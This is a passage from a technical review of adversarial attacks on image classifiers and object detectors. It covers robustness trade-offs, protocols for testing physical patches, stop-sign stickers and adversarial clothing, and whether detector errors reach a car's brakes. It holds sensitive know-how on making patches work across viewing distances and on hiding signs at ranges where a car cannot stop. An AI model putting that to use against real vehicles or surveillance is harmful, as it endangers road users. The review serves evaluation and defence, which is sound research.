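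In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained some CIFAR-10 networks against pixel attacks with ε = 4/255, others against the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used, and others against both.

| Training | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under rotation and shift | Accuracy under the stronger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
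| Standard | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 71.0% | about 9% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | about 83% | 0.0% |
| Both | – | – | 65.7% |

*The last column lets the attacker choose the stronger attack for each picture. The "about" figures follow from published averages.*

Only the network that scores 9% on rotations and shifts resists pixel attacks, so judging safety by those scores alone would misleadingly favor the network that scores 83%. Standard training and training on rotations produce very different geometric scores, but neither provides any robustness to pixel attacks.

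However, the two goals conflict only partly. Joint training reached 65.7% in the last column, about five points below the 71.0% that a single network could reach if the goals did not conflict at all.

Tramèr and Boneh then allowed combined attacks, such as half the permitted rotation with half the permitted pixel change. These reduced the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and an equivalent MNIST network's from 83.8% to 62.6%. Combined attacks are closer to physical ones, because a camera always captures a printed pattern from some angle. But a physical attacker doesn't have to give up part of the perturbation to get the rotation.

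### Why the two goals might conflict

Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with a simplified picture whose label *y* is +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the label plus moderate noise. Each of *d* weak pixels leans towards the label by only η = α/√*d*, under noise with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 2 and *d* = 10,000, η is 0.02. A classifier can read the strong pixel or add up the weak ones:

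| Classifier | No attack | Every pixel changed by 0.04 | Strong pixel moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the strong pixel's usual place | 97.7% | 97.3% | 50.8% |
| Adds up the weak pixels | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

*Accuracy calculated from the model.*

A change of 0.04 is enough to make every weak pixel lean the wrong way, but it is tiny next to the strong pixel's value. Moving the strong pixel has the opposite effect. It leaves the sum of the weak pixels intact but puts an almost uninformative pixel where the first classifier looks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier avoids this choice. If a shift can move the strong pixel to any of *N* places, the average error under the two attacks is at least

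$$\tfrac12-O\!\left(1/\sqrt{N}\right)$$

which approaches the ½ that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

The proof relies on the strong pixel looking so much like the noise around it that it is hard to find once it has moved. A real stop sign stands out from its surroundings wherever it is. So the theorem shows how a conflict can arise, but the jointly trained network's 65.7% shows that a much better compromise is possible on real pictures.

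Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random rotations and shifts, which are closer to ordinary use than the worst ones. In their model, the strong feature stays in place and matches the label with probability *p*, while a rotation rearranges the weak features. If *A* is the accuracy under pixel attack and *S* the accuracy on randomly rotated inputs, then

$$S\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-A)$$

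With *p* = 0.8, a classifier that keeps 80% accuracy under attack can classify at most 80% of rotated inputs correctly. A classifier can do better on rotated inputs only by using the weak features, which a pixel attack can override.

They also measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees either way:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
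|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Rotated pictures | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Pixel attacks | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Pixel attacks on rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| The same, with gradually increasing difficulty | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |

*Accuracy of the network VGG16.*

Training on pixel attacks alone barely reduced accuracy under rotation. The large losses came from training for both kinds of robustness at once. The training method caused part of these losses, since gradually increasing the difficulty improved all three scores. Training for one goal after the other did not work, and a network trained on pixel attacks and then on rotated pictures had 0% accuracy under pixel attack.

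The first two rows are both already near zero, so they cannot show whether rotation training makes a network easier to attack. Using smaller pixel changes, Kamath and colleagues found that networks trained on a wider range of rotations were less resistant to attack, including networks designed to handle rotations.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, give a geometric reason why ignoring an object's position can make a classifier easier to fool. A linear classifier that ignores position must give every pixel the same weight, so it can only compare average brightness. Suppose the classifier must sort 28-by-28 grey images by whether a single pixel is lighter or darker than the rest by 1. If the pixel's position is fixed, the two classes are a distance of 2 apart. If the classifier has to ignore position, the gap along the only direction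 it can use shrinks to 2/28, or about 0.07, so a perturbation 28 times smaller can change the label. They prove a similar result for neural networks, but only in some simple cases.

By contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks with rotation and scale symmetry built into their filters withstand pixel attacks significantly better than ordinary ones, without adversarial training. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kamath and colleagues, whose main result concerns widening the range of rotations in training. But networks without adversarial training scored at or near zero in both CIFAR-10 tables above, so the size of such an advantage depends heavily on the strength of the attack.

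### Invariance can help a perturbation survive

A perturbation that fools a completely invariant classifier once will also fool it after every transformation, as Gao and colleagues argued about random preprocessing defences. How much this helps an attacker against a real classifier depends on how the classifier became invariant. Azulay and Weiss found that classifiers learn tolerance mainly for pictures similar to their training images, which fits Luo and colleagues' explanation of why a crop disrupts a perturbation but not recognition of the object. By contrast, a network without subsampling tolerates shifts of any pattern, which would include a perturbation. Two classifiers could therefore be equally robust to shifts on clean pictures, even though a one-pixel shift disables an attack on only one of them.

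### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, which creates another grid that a shift can disrupt. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 uses patches 14 pixels wide. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports that small cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, substantially improved the model's performance on adversarial pictures and largely preserved it on clean ones. The benefit dropped sharply at shifts of 14 and 28 pixels, which move whole patches without changing their contents. Good performance on shifted clean pictures therefore did not mean that perturbations would survive the same shifts. However, the attacks in this test did not account for the shifts, and random resizing also looked effective against attacks that did not account for it.

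Scores for different geometric changes don't predict each other well either. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well features from DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, could outline objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.762 on normal pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a design change made convolutional networks much more robust to shifts but did not significantly help with rotation or scaling.

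Training data also affects which weaknesses a model has. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models of the same design and found that their rankings changed with the type of perturbation. Its "geometric" attacks cover parts of the picture with masks, so they don't test rotation or scale. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) uses "adversarial accuracy" to mean accuracy under the worst shift, with no adversarial pattern added. Anyone comparing such scores has to check what the attacker could change.

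The newer results support the view that a model's score on one kind of robustness is a poor guide to its score on another. They are weaker evidence about the trade-off, because a good test would train the same large model for increasing geometric robustness and measure its resistance to pixel attacks at each stage. Comparisons between existing models can mislead. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, notes that early claims that vision transformers were more robust often came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

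### How to use a geometric score

A low geometric score is evidence that a classifier can be fooled without a perturbation. Someone who can tilt or move an object might need to try only a few positions, since the worst of ten random choices cut the ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to 48%. The score is also the clean baseline for an attack test.

A high score for robustness to rotation, shift and scale doesn't show whether a model resists perturbations, and also testing perturbed pictures at their original size may not be enough. *In Transformer We Trust?* describes perturbations that are harmless until software rescales the picture, and that transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. A model could therefore correctly classify clean pictures at every scale and perturbed pictures at their original size, but still fail when software rescales a perturbed picture.

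## How should an attack be tested across distances and angles?

A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. A successful attack shows that someone can fool the model, but not how often. Let Δ be the set of patterns an attacker could make, *s*(δ) the share of relevant views in which pattern δ works, and τ the share that would be dangerous. A test might support one of two claims:

$$\text{vulnerable: } s(\delta)\ge\tau\ \text{ for some }\delta\in\Delta\qquad\qquad\text{safe: } s(\delta)<\tau\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta$$

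One pattern that fools a vision system across a range of distances and angles is enough to prove that such an attack is possible, but no number of failed patterns can prove that it is impossible, because an attacker may find a better one.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* shows how much the result can depend on which version of a detector the attack was designed to fool. The researchers printed patterns on shirts and trousers, filmed two people wearing them, and checked whether the detector Faster R-CNN still found the wearers. An adversarially trained version of the detector missed them in only 5.5% of frames when the clothes were designed to fool the ordinary version, but in 76.6% when the clothes were designed to fool the adversarially trained version itself. The first test alone would have made the training look successful.

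The size of the pattern matters too. In a digital test, the same researchers used a defence that limits how strongly any part of a picture can activate the network. With patches of the usual size, the defended detector's average precision stayed above 53%, compared with 37% without the defence. They then made the patches 50% wider. The defended detector still scored above 60% on patches designed to attack the undefended one, but patches designed to attack the defended detector removed the defence's whole advantage.

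Yuan and Zhang made patches with different amounts of expectation over transformation and tested them in reconstructed scenes. Patches made without it almost never worked away from the original camera position. Sampling rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5% helped only slightly. Patches made with rotations of up to 20 degrees and scales from 0.7 to 1.25 worked over a much wider range of viewpoints, and going beyond that brought no consistent gain. A tester who sampled only the smaller changes could have concluded that the classifier was safe from most viewpoints. To support a claim of safety, testers therefore need to optimise attacks against the system as deployed, including its defences, and for the distances and angles that the claim covers.

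Unpublished failures distort the evidence in the other direction. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* mentions physical tests on detectors that the patches were not designed for, but gives no figures because the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those figures would have helped readers judge the threat from attackers who lack access to the model.

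### Baselines and controls

A test needs a clean baseline at every distance and angle, because detectors also miss more unaltered objects as the camera moves away. There are two common ways to use it. One is to subtract the clean failure rate, as Yuan and Zhang do. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, a benchmark of patch attacks on photographs of real traffic signs, count only the signs that the detector finds when they are clean:

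$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{signs found when clean but missed with the patch}}{\text{signs found when clean}}$$

The choice of measure changes the reported effect considerably. In one test, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of clean signs and 50.5% of signs with a small patch. A report could correctly give the effect as 50.5% missed, an increase of 30.3 percentage points, or a success rate of 39.2%.

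The success rate requires two pictures of each sign from the same position, one with the patch and one without. These pairs are easy to produce when software inserts the patch but hard to take on a road. The success rate also covers a different set of signs at each distance, which made the destruction rates from the 2017 stop-sign tests hard to compare. Subtraction requires only the same mix of views with and without the patch.

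All of these figures depend on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. The clothing test used a threshold of 50%, while the two 2018 stop-sign tests on Faster R-CNN used 30% and 80%. A higher threshold produces more misses with or without an attack, so a hiding attack looks more effective unless it is compared with a baseline at the same threshold.

A patch can also hide an object by covering part of it or adding clutter, so the test should include a harmless pattern of the same size in the same place as a control. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* uses a patch of random noise as the control in a digital test. The clean score is 100% by definition because the researchers used the detector's own output on clean pictures as the correct answer.

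| Detector | Noise patch | Adversarial patch | Share of the drop that noise alone causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to design the patch) | 92.2% | 22.2% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5% | 68.9% | 18% |
| DETR | 77.7% | 48.9% | 44% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4% | 78.3% | 53% |

*Average precision for people. The last column follows from the other two.*

On YOLOv2, the adversarial pattern causes almost all of the drop. On YOLOv5x, random noise would have caused more than half of it, so a test without the random-noise control would have greatly overstated how well the patch transfers.

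Controls are just as useful for judging a defence. One defence in the clothing study, Segment and Complete, removes regions that look like patches. In a digital test with random, harmless textures on the clothes, it cut the detector's average precision from 88.5% to 48.5%. The defence makes people in ordinary patterned clothes harder to find, which a test with adversarial clothes alone would have missed.

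### Choosing the test conditions

The final test should use conditions that were not used to design the pattern. How different they should be depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to alter one particular sign can photograph it first, so new camera positions are enough. But if he distributes stickers for any stop sign, they should be tested on signs he has never seen. When Yuan and Zhang moved targeted patches from an object in one scene to the same kind of object in another, such as from one book to another, the success rate fell almost to what it was without a patch.

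*VIPA*, the study of projected patterns, tests only new positions around the same object, but other studies could copy two of its practices. It lists the distance and the horizontal and vertical angles of all 20 test views for one scene. It also compares attack methods by projecting each pattern in turn while the camera stays in place, so no method benefits from easier views.

Choosing which pattern to test can also introduce bias. *AngleRoCL* (2025), which measures an "Angle-Aware Attack Success Rate", includes only the best-performing patch from each older method in its comparison. This is reasonable if the best patch is chosen on different pictures from those used for the final score. If the same pictures are used for both, luck inflates the score. For example, if ten patches each truly work in 50% of views and a researcher tests each on 100 random views, the best of the ten will score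 about 58% on average.

The ratio of the farthest to the nearest camera distance describes a test's range better than the number of metres does. This ratio was 1.2 in the turtle simulation, 3 in *The Outline of Deception* and 8 in the 2017 laboratory test of stickers on stop signs, compared with 10 for a car that approaches from 60 m to 6 m.

The spacing of the distances matters too. If six positions are evenly spaced from 60 m to 6 m, the last step is from 16.8 m to 6 m, which makes the sign 2.8 times as wide in the picture. With positions at 60, 38, 24, 15, 9.5 and 6 m, its width grows by a factor of about 1.6 at each step.

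Small prints are cheaper than full-size signs, but they change the effective distance. A sign that fills the 21 cm width of an A4 page and is photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 m has the same width in pixels as a 75 cm sign photographed from about 1.8 to 5.4 m. *The Outline of Deception* used A4 prints at these distances, so its results provide little evidence of how the attack would affect a car that has to recognise a sign from 30 m.

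Matching a printed sign's width in pixels to that of a real sign does not reproduce a road scene. A page on an office wall has different lighting and surroundings, and no motion blur. In the 2017 tests, the detector missed most of the clean A4 signs from 1.5 m. A detector that missed most real stop signs from 5 m, where they appear about as wide, would be useless in a car, so the prints were probably harder to recognise than real signs.

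Cropping by hand weakens such a test, as it did with the 2017 stickers. Marking objects by hand is harmless if researchers use the marks only to score the output. In the clothing study, researchers drew the correct box around each person but gave the detector the whole scene, so it still had to find the person.

### How many photographs are enough?

The classifier gave the 3D-printed turtle the attacker's label in 82 of 100 photographs. If those photographs were a random sample, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would be

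$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* = 0.82, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96. This gives about 73% to 88%. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. The photographers chose their own positions around the turtle, and if they happened to favour easy ones, taking a thousand photographs in the same way would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the truth.

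A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. The stickers that worked in all 15 laboratory photographs of a stop sign could have a true success rate as low as 80%. By the same formula, an attack that fails in all of 100 randomly chosen views could still work in up to 3.7% of all possible views.

Video creates a further problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a test has *n* frames in total, with *m* frames from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a drive, the frames are worth about as much as

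$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent photographs. Take five drives of 40 frames each, with an attack that works in 82% of the 200 frames. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 76% to 87%. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 frames are worth only about ten photographs, and the interval widens to roughly 51% to 95%. Filming at a higher frame rate would hardly help, but more drives would.

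The clothing study has the same limitation. Its published rates are all consistent with a total of 128 frames. If those frames were independent, the 76.6% rate would have a confidence interval of about 69% to 83%, but they show only two people, both between 178 and 188 cm tall. The difference between 5.5% and 76.6% is far too large to be sampling error, though the exact rates may not hold for other wearers.

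### Mapping where a patch works

An average can hide the range in which an attack works. Yuan and Zhang therefore propose to report a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}$$

Here θ describes one viewing condition, such as a distance and an angle, Θ is the full set of conditions under study, and *S*(θ) is 1 if the attack works there. In practice, they estimate the envelope by dividing the views into bins and giving a success rate for each. The bins matter because an overall rate, such as the 45% of photographs in which their printed patches worked, doesn't show how success varies with the view.

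One can use the bins to estimate how an attack would affect a particular camera. The table shows two cameras that start more than 3 m from the object and end within 1 m of it. One approaches head-on, and the other views the object at an increasing angle as it passes.

| Distance | Head-on camera | Passing camera |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% |
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 0.2% |
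| Average, if each range has equal weight | 49% | 23% |

*Success of the same printed patches. The passing camera is 15 to 45 degrees to the side until the last metre, then more than 45 degrees.*

Neither camera would experience the overall 45%. The comparison is approximate, because the bins may contain different mixtures of objects.

Testing a printed patch from hundreds of positions takes a lot of work, so Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to do most of the testing in a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction of the scene, with the patch attached to the object's surface. To check the method, they attached printed copies of the same patches to the real objects, photographed them, and rendered the reconstruction from the estimated camera position of each photograph.

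The 99.3% agreement reported for AdvScene between simulated and physical success rates compares only the two overall averages, 46.0% and 45.3%. The simpler method of pasting a warped flat patch onto the picture reached 93.5% on the same measure, even though its prediction was off by 60 percentage points in one bin, because its errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Averaged over the eight bins, predictions differed from the photographed results by about 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for the flat patches. This still supports AdvScene, but less strongly than the 99.3% figure suggests. Even a perfect match within a bin would not show that the same individual views succeed in both simulation and photographs.

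AdvScene is less reliable beyond 3 m, so Yuan and Zhang limit their main conclusions to shorter distances, which is a serious restriction for road signs. They also tested 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, but had no printed patches in those scenes to check the results against.

The larger tests used 2,457 rendered views per scene, changing nine properties of the camera one at a time. As a car moves, its distance and viewing angle change together, and sweeps that change one property at a time can miss the effects of such combinations. For example, views of the printed patches from more than 45 degrees to the side were almost harmless within 1 m but among the most dangerous from 1 to 3 m.

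Results in the driving scenes also depended on which way the camera moved. The signs stood at the roadside and the original view was not head-on, so the sign looked more slanted when the camera moved one way and less slanted when it moved the other. A tester who covers only one side and assumes the other mirrors it could miss much of the range of distances and angles at which the attack works.

### Testing with a screen and cardboard people

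*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches* instead uses a fully physical test under tightly controlled conditions. The researchers stood life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and placed a screen in front of each to display the patches. Since neither the screen nor the figure moves between patches, every patch appears at the same size, in the same place and on a person in the same pose. A black screen and random noise serve as controls.

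They tested at 2 to 9 m, a ratio of 4.5, with the camera up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. Their patches consist of small areas of uniform colour, which should survive rescaling better than fine detail, and they beat an older design at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but their effectiveness sometimes rose or fell sharply, so a test at only two or three distances could easily give the wrong trend.

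The protocol is better suited to comparing patches than to predicting how well they would work on a street. A screen emits light, has no printing errors and does not crease. A cardboard person is flat, so when viewed from the side, the figure narrows along with the patch, unlike a real body. When real people carried the patches, both designs were only partly successful and failed in most poses where the wearer had turned or moved sideways.

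Another weakness is that the measure doesn't show how often a patch hides someone. The researchers took the detector's highest score for a person in each frame and averaged it over the frames. Suppose one patch lowers the score to 0.6 in every frame, while another leaves it at 0.9 in half of them and lowers it to 0.3 in the rest. Both average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5, only the second patch hides anyone, and it does so in half the frames.

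### Filming adversarial clothes from every side

The clothing study treats the person more realistically and tests more defences. The actors turned in circles 4 m from the camera, and the researchers took evenly spaced frames from the video. They counted the attack as successful if no box with a confidence above 50% overlapped the person at least moderately. They designed one set of clothes to fool three versions of Faster R-CNN at once, one undefended, one adversarially trained and one with limited activations.

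| Version of Faster R-CNN | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| Information Distribution Based Defense | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |

*Share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, for the undefended detector and five of the nine defences.*

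The second and third defences in the table looked effective against the first set of clothes but failed against the second, although the researchers had not designed the clothes to defeat either defence. The last two defences have exactly the same rates as the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes in the study. They apparently did not change the outcome in any frame, so "breaking" them is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

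The clothes worked more than 80% of the time against every defence when the wearer faced the camera. Most of the defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, where the camera sees less of the pattern. Many earlier studies of patches on people tested only from the front, which is the attacker's best angle.

The researchers also repeated the turning test at several distances. The attack's success rate generally fell with distance but stayed above 20% against every defence. It did not fall against the adversarially trained detector, and the researchers suggest that this detector is worse at finding small, distant people. If so, it would have missed some people whatever they wore, and a run with ordinary clothes at each distance would have shown how many.

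Simulation again predicted the ranking of defences poorly. A defence called Jedi scored best against the three-version pattern in the digital test but came fifth of nine against the printed clothes, where the detector using it missed the wearer in 87.5% of frames.

### Synthetic signs and real photographs

REAP measures the gap between simple and realistic simulations. Hingun and colleagues collected 14,651 signs from street photographs taken around the world. For each sign, they worked out how a flat patch would look from that camera position and in that light, so that software can insert any patch to match. For comparison, they built a simpler test of a kind common in earlier work, which places one clean drawing of each type of sign on varied backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees.

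| Detector | Small patch, drawings | Small patch, photographs | Large patches, drawings | Large patches, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

*Attack success rates. The small patch is 10 inches square, and the large setting uses two patches of 10 by 20 inches. DINO here is a detector, not the pretrained DINOv2 model.*

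Tests on the drawings overstated the attack's success every time, by up to 50 percentage points in this table. They also showed little about which types of sign were most vulnerable. Much of the gap comes from lighting. Without the lighting adjustment, success on the photographs rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, because the inserted patches were often unrealistically bright.

Another part of the gap may come from what each patch was tested on rather than from realism. In the simple test, a patch had to work on only one drawing, the one used to design it, while in the realistic test it had to work on many real signs that weren't used in its design.

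Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their evidence supports this for small patches, but it rests partly on failed attacks, and in the main version of the benchmark the attacker had only five photographs from which to design each patch. In that version, small patches increased the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. In a version with fewer types of sign and 50 photographs per patch, the published rates imply an increase of 23 to 32 points, although the paper's text gives 8 to 12.

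They checked whether their attacks were too weak. Designing a separate patch for every sign raised success against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%, while adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation made no real difference. They call the success rate of the separate patches an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve, but that would be true only if the optimiser had found the best possible patch for each sign. They also say the result needs further research before it can be fully trusted.

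The adversarially trained version of DINO missed 6.1% of clean signs but only 1.1% of signs with a small adversarial patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches it saw in training. Testing it with a harmless patch of the same size would show whether any rectangle now helps it find a sign. The same control would also help with the large patches, which would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign and so might cause misses partly by blocking the sign from view.

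REAP is still a simulation. To check its realism, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, and compared the position and colours of the real patches with those of the rendered ones. They did not compare how often real and rendered patches fooled a detector, which AdvScene does.

### What a report should state

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* recommends reporting whether an attack persists over time, whether it works on every type of sensor in use, how its effect varies with camera and distance, and how realistic its carrier (such as a large board or a shirt) is. Wei and colleagues note that attacks usually trade effectiveness, stealth and robustness against each other, so reports of a success rate should also describe how visible the pattern is. The table adds the design choices above and gives an example of an adequate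 statement for each.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Object and distances | 75 cm sign at 60, 38, 24, 15, 9.5 and 6 m |
| Angles | Horizontal and vertical angle of every camera position |
| Attacker | Full access to the detector and its defence; pattern optimised for the whole distance range |
| Pattern | Printed size, share of the object covered, and a photograph |
| Baseline and controls | Results for the bare sign, a grey patch and a noise patch at every distance |
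| New conditions | Five signs and all camera positions kept out of the design |
| Model's input | Whole frames from a named camera; detections count above 50% confidence |
| Sample | 20 drives of 40 frames, with the interval calculated from drives |
| Results | Success in each distance and angle bin, and the longest unbroken run of misses |
| Failures | Every pattern and model tested, including those where the attack did not work |

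## Do misread frames change what a vehicle does?

A car photographs the same sign many times as it approaches, so a few misread frames may not affect how it drives. Lu and colleagues therefore argued in July 2017 that "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm" over recent frames would defeat adversarial stop signs. Their road test recorded the detector's output for each frame, but they did not implement the voting algorithm or connect the detector to a car's brakes. Researchers have since tested adversarial signs on a complete driving system in a simulator and on the sign-recognition systems of production cars.

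### What a vote over frames does

Suppose a detector misses a sign in a share *p* of frames, each independently of the others, and the car registers the sign only if it appears in at least five of the last nine frames. The chance that the car misses the sign is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

The vote makes an attack less likely to succeed if it works in a minority of frames and more likely to succeed if it works in most. When the detector misses the sign in 30% of frames, the car misses it 10% of the time. When the detector misses it in 70% of frames, the car misses it 90% of the time.

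Voting also works only if the detector usually finds real signs. In the 2017 laboratory test, YOLO found the unaltered printed signs in only 28% of photographs taken from 1.5 m. At that rate, the nine-frame vote would register a real sign about 8% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also relied on a car reading the sign correctly in many frames from far away, but a car tends to miss even an unaltered sign in its first frames.

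### When one detection is enough

Some systems register a sign as soon as they have detected it once. If an attack succeeds in a share *s* of *n* independent frames, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear are then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=s^n\qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-s)^n$$

A typical car camera records 20 frames per second. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame has only a 12% chance of hiding it in all 20. An attack with a 10% chance of making a sign appear in each frame has an 88% chance of making it appear at least once. With a majority vote over the 20 frames, the hiding attack would almost always succeed, and the appearing attack would succeed less than once in a million attempts.

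Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, however, so their outcomes are not independent. A simple way to allow for this is to treat the 20 frames as a smaller number of independent groups, with the same outcome for every frame in a group:

| Independent groups | Hiding, 90% success per frame | Appearing, 10% success per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
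| 1 | 90% | 10% |

Correlation therefore helps a hiding attack, because the car has fewer separate chances to detect the real sign. It hinders an appearing attack, because the attacker also has fewer separate chances to produce a false one.

Differences between distances have the opposite effect. If an attack always works at 18 of the 20 camera positions and never at the other two, it hides the sign in 90% of frames, but the car still detects the sign on every approach. An average over frames can't distinguish this attack from one that hides the sign completely on nine approaches out of ten.

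### From the detector to the brakes

In a self-driving system, a tracker, a planner and a controller come between the detector and the brakes. The tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame. Most trackers use a Kalman filter, as Li and Velipasalar explain in *Weighted Average Precision* (2020). The filter predicts where the object should be in the next frame, then averages that with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. If the detector misses the object, the tracker can continue for a while on predictions alone.

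Two settings determine how much tracking helps. A tracker accepts an object only after *H* detections in a row and drops it only after *R* misses in a row. Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system, uses *H* = 4 and *R* = 6, while a tracker from one research paper uses *R* = 40. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independent of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign in all of the next six frames is 53%, compared with 1.5% for the next 40. If the chance per frame is 50%, the chance of six misses in a row is less than 2%.

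A tracker gives much less protection if it has never accepted the sign. With a 10% detection rate, the chance of detecting the sign in all of the next four frames is one in 10,000. The tracker helps if the car has already detected the sign clearly, but otherwise it causes occasional detections to be ignored.

Li and Velipasalar conclude from earlier research that tracking makes attacks harder but that a sustained attack can still succeed. They contribute a defence that compares the detector's output on the original frame with its output on a slightly altered copy, and flags an attack only if the two outputs disagree for more than *R* frames.

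Once the tracker has accepted a stop sign, the planner decides to stop and the controller applies the brakes. At speed *v* and a constant deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| Speed | Firm braking, 6.0 m/s² | Gentle braking, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

*Braking distances, without any delay before the brakes act.*

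If the car first detects the sign from within its stopping distance, it cannot stop at the line. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign therefore doesn't have to hide it at close range. For example, the third printed pattern that Lu and colleagues tested in December 2017 mostly stopped working at close range, but if the car were travelling fast enough, the detector might still detect the sign too late for the car to stop.

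### Published attacks in a simulated driving loop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a complete driving system run the sign. They used the sticker method described earlier (Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2) and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. The detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

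They printed full-size signs and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 m to 4 m away, to measure how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they simulated a car with a Kalman-filter tracker and Apollo's lane-following planner, and deleted its stop-sign detections at random to match the measured rates. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

None of the published attacks made the car cross the stop line. But in tests of the detector alone, their success rates were 71% for RP2 on YOLOv2, 53% for both SIB and FTE on YOLOv3, 41% for FTE on YOLOv5 and 5% for SIB on Faster R-CNN.

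The gap between the 71% and the zero violations looks like strong evidence that the rest of the system absorbs detector errors. The detection rates for YOLOv2 point to a simpler explanation:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Published RP2 stickers | Redesigned stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 34.2% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 12.0% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 0% |
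| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0% |

*Share of frames in which YOLOv2 found the stop sign.*

The 71% is an average over all nine ranges, including the five beyond 20 m, where YOLOv2 could not find the unaltered sign either. YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, averaged over the same ranges. The stickers therefore added only about five percentage points, all within 10 m, where a car at 25 mph has no room left to stop. The attack hardly affected the detector at distances where the car could still stop, so the tracker had few extra misses to compensate for.

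The SIB attack on YOLOv3 gave a similar result. At 30 mph, a car must detect the sign from at least 15 m away. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector found the unaltered sign in every frame and the attacked sign in 90% of frames, well above the rate the tracker needed.

### What the redesigned attack changed

Wang and colleagues traced the weakness to the distances for which the attacks had optimised. Earlier attacks sampled the size of the sign in the picture uniformly, although a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. If *L* is the sign's width, *f* the focal length in pixels and *D* the distance, the sign is *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide. The frames are evenly spaced in *D*, so the share of frames at each size is

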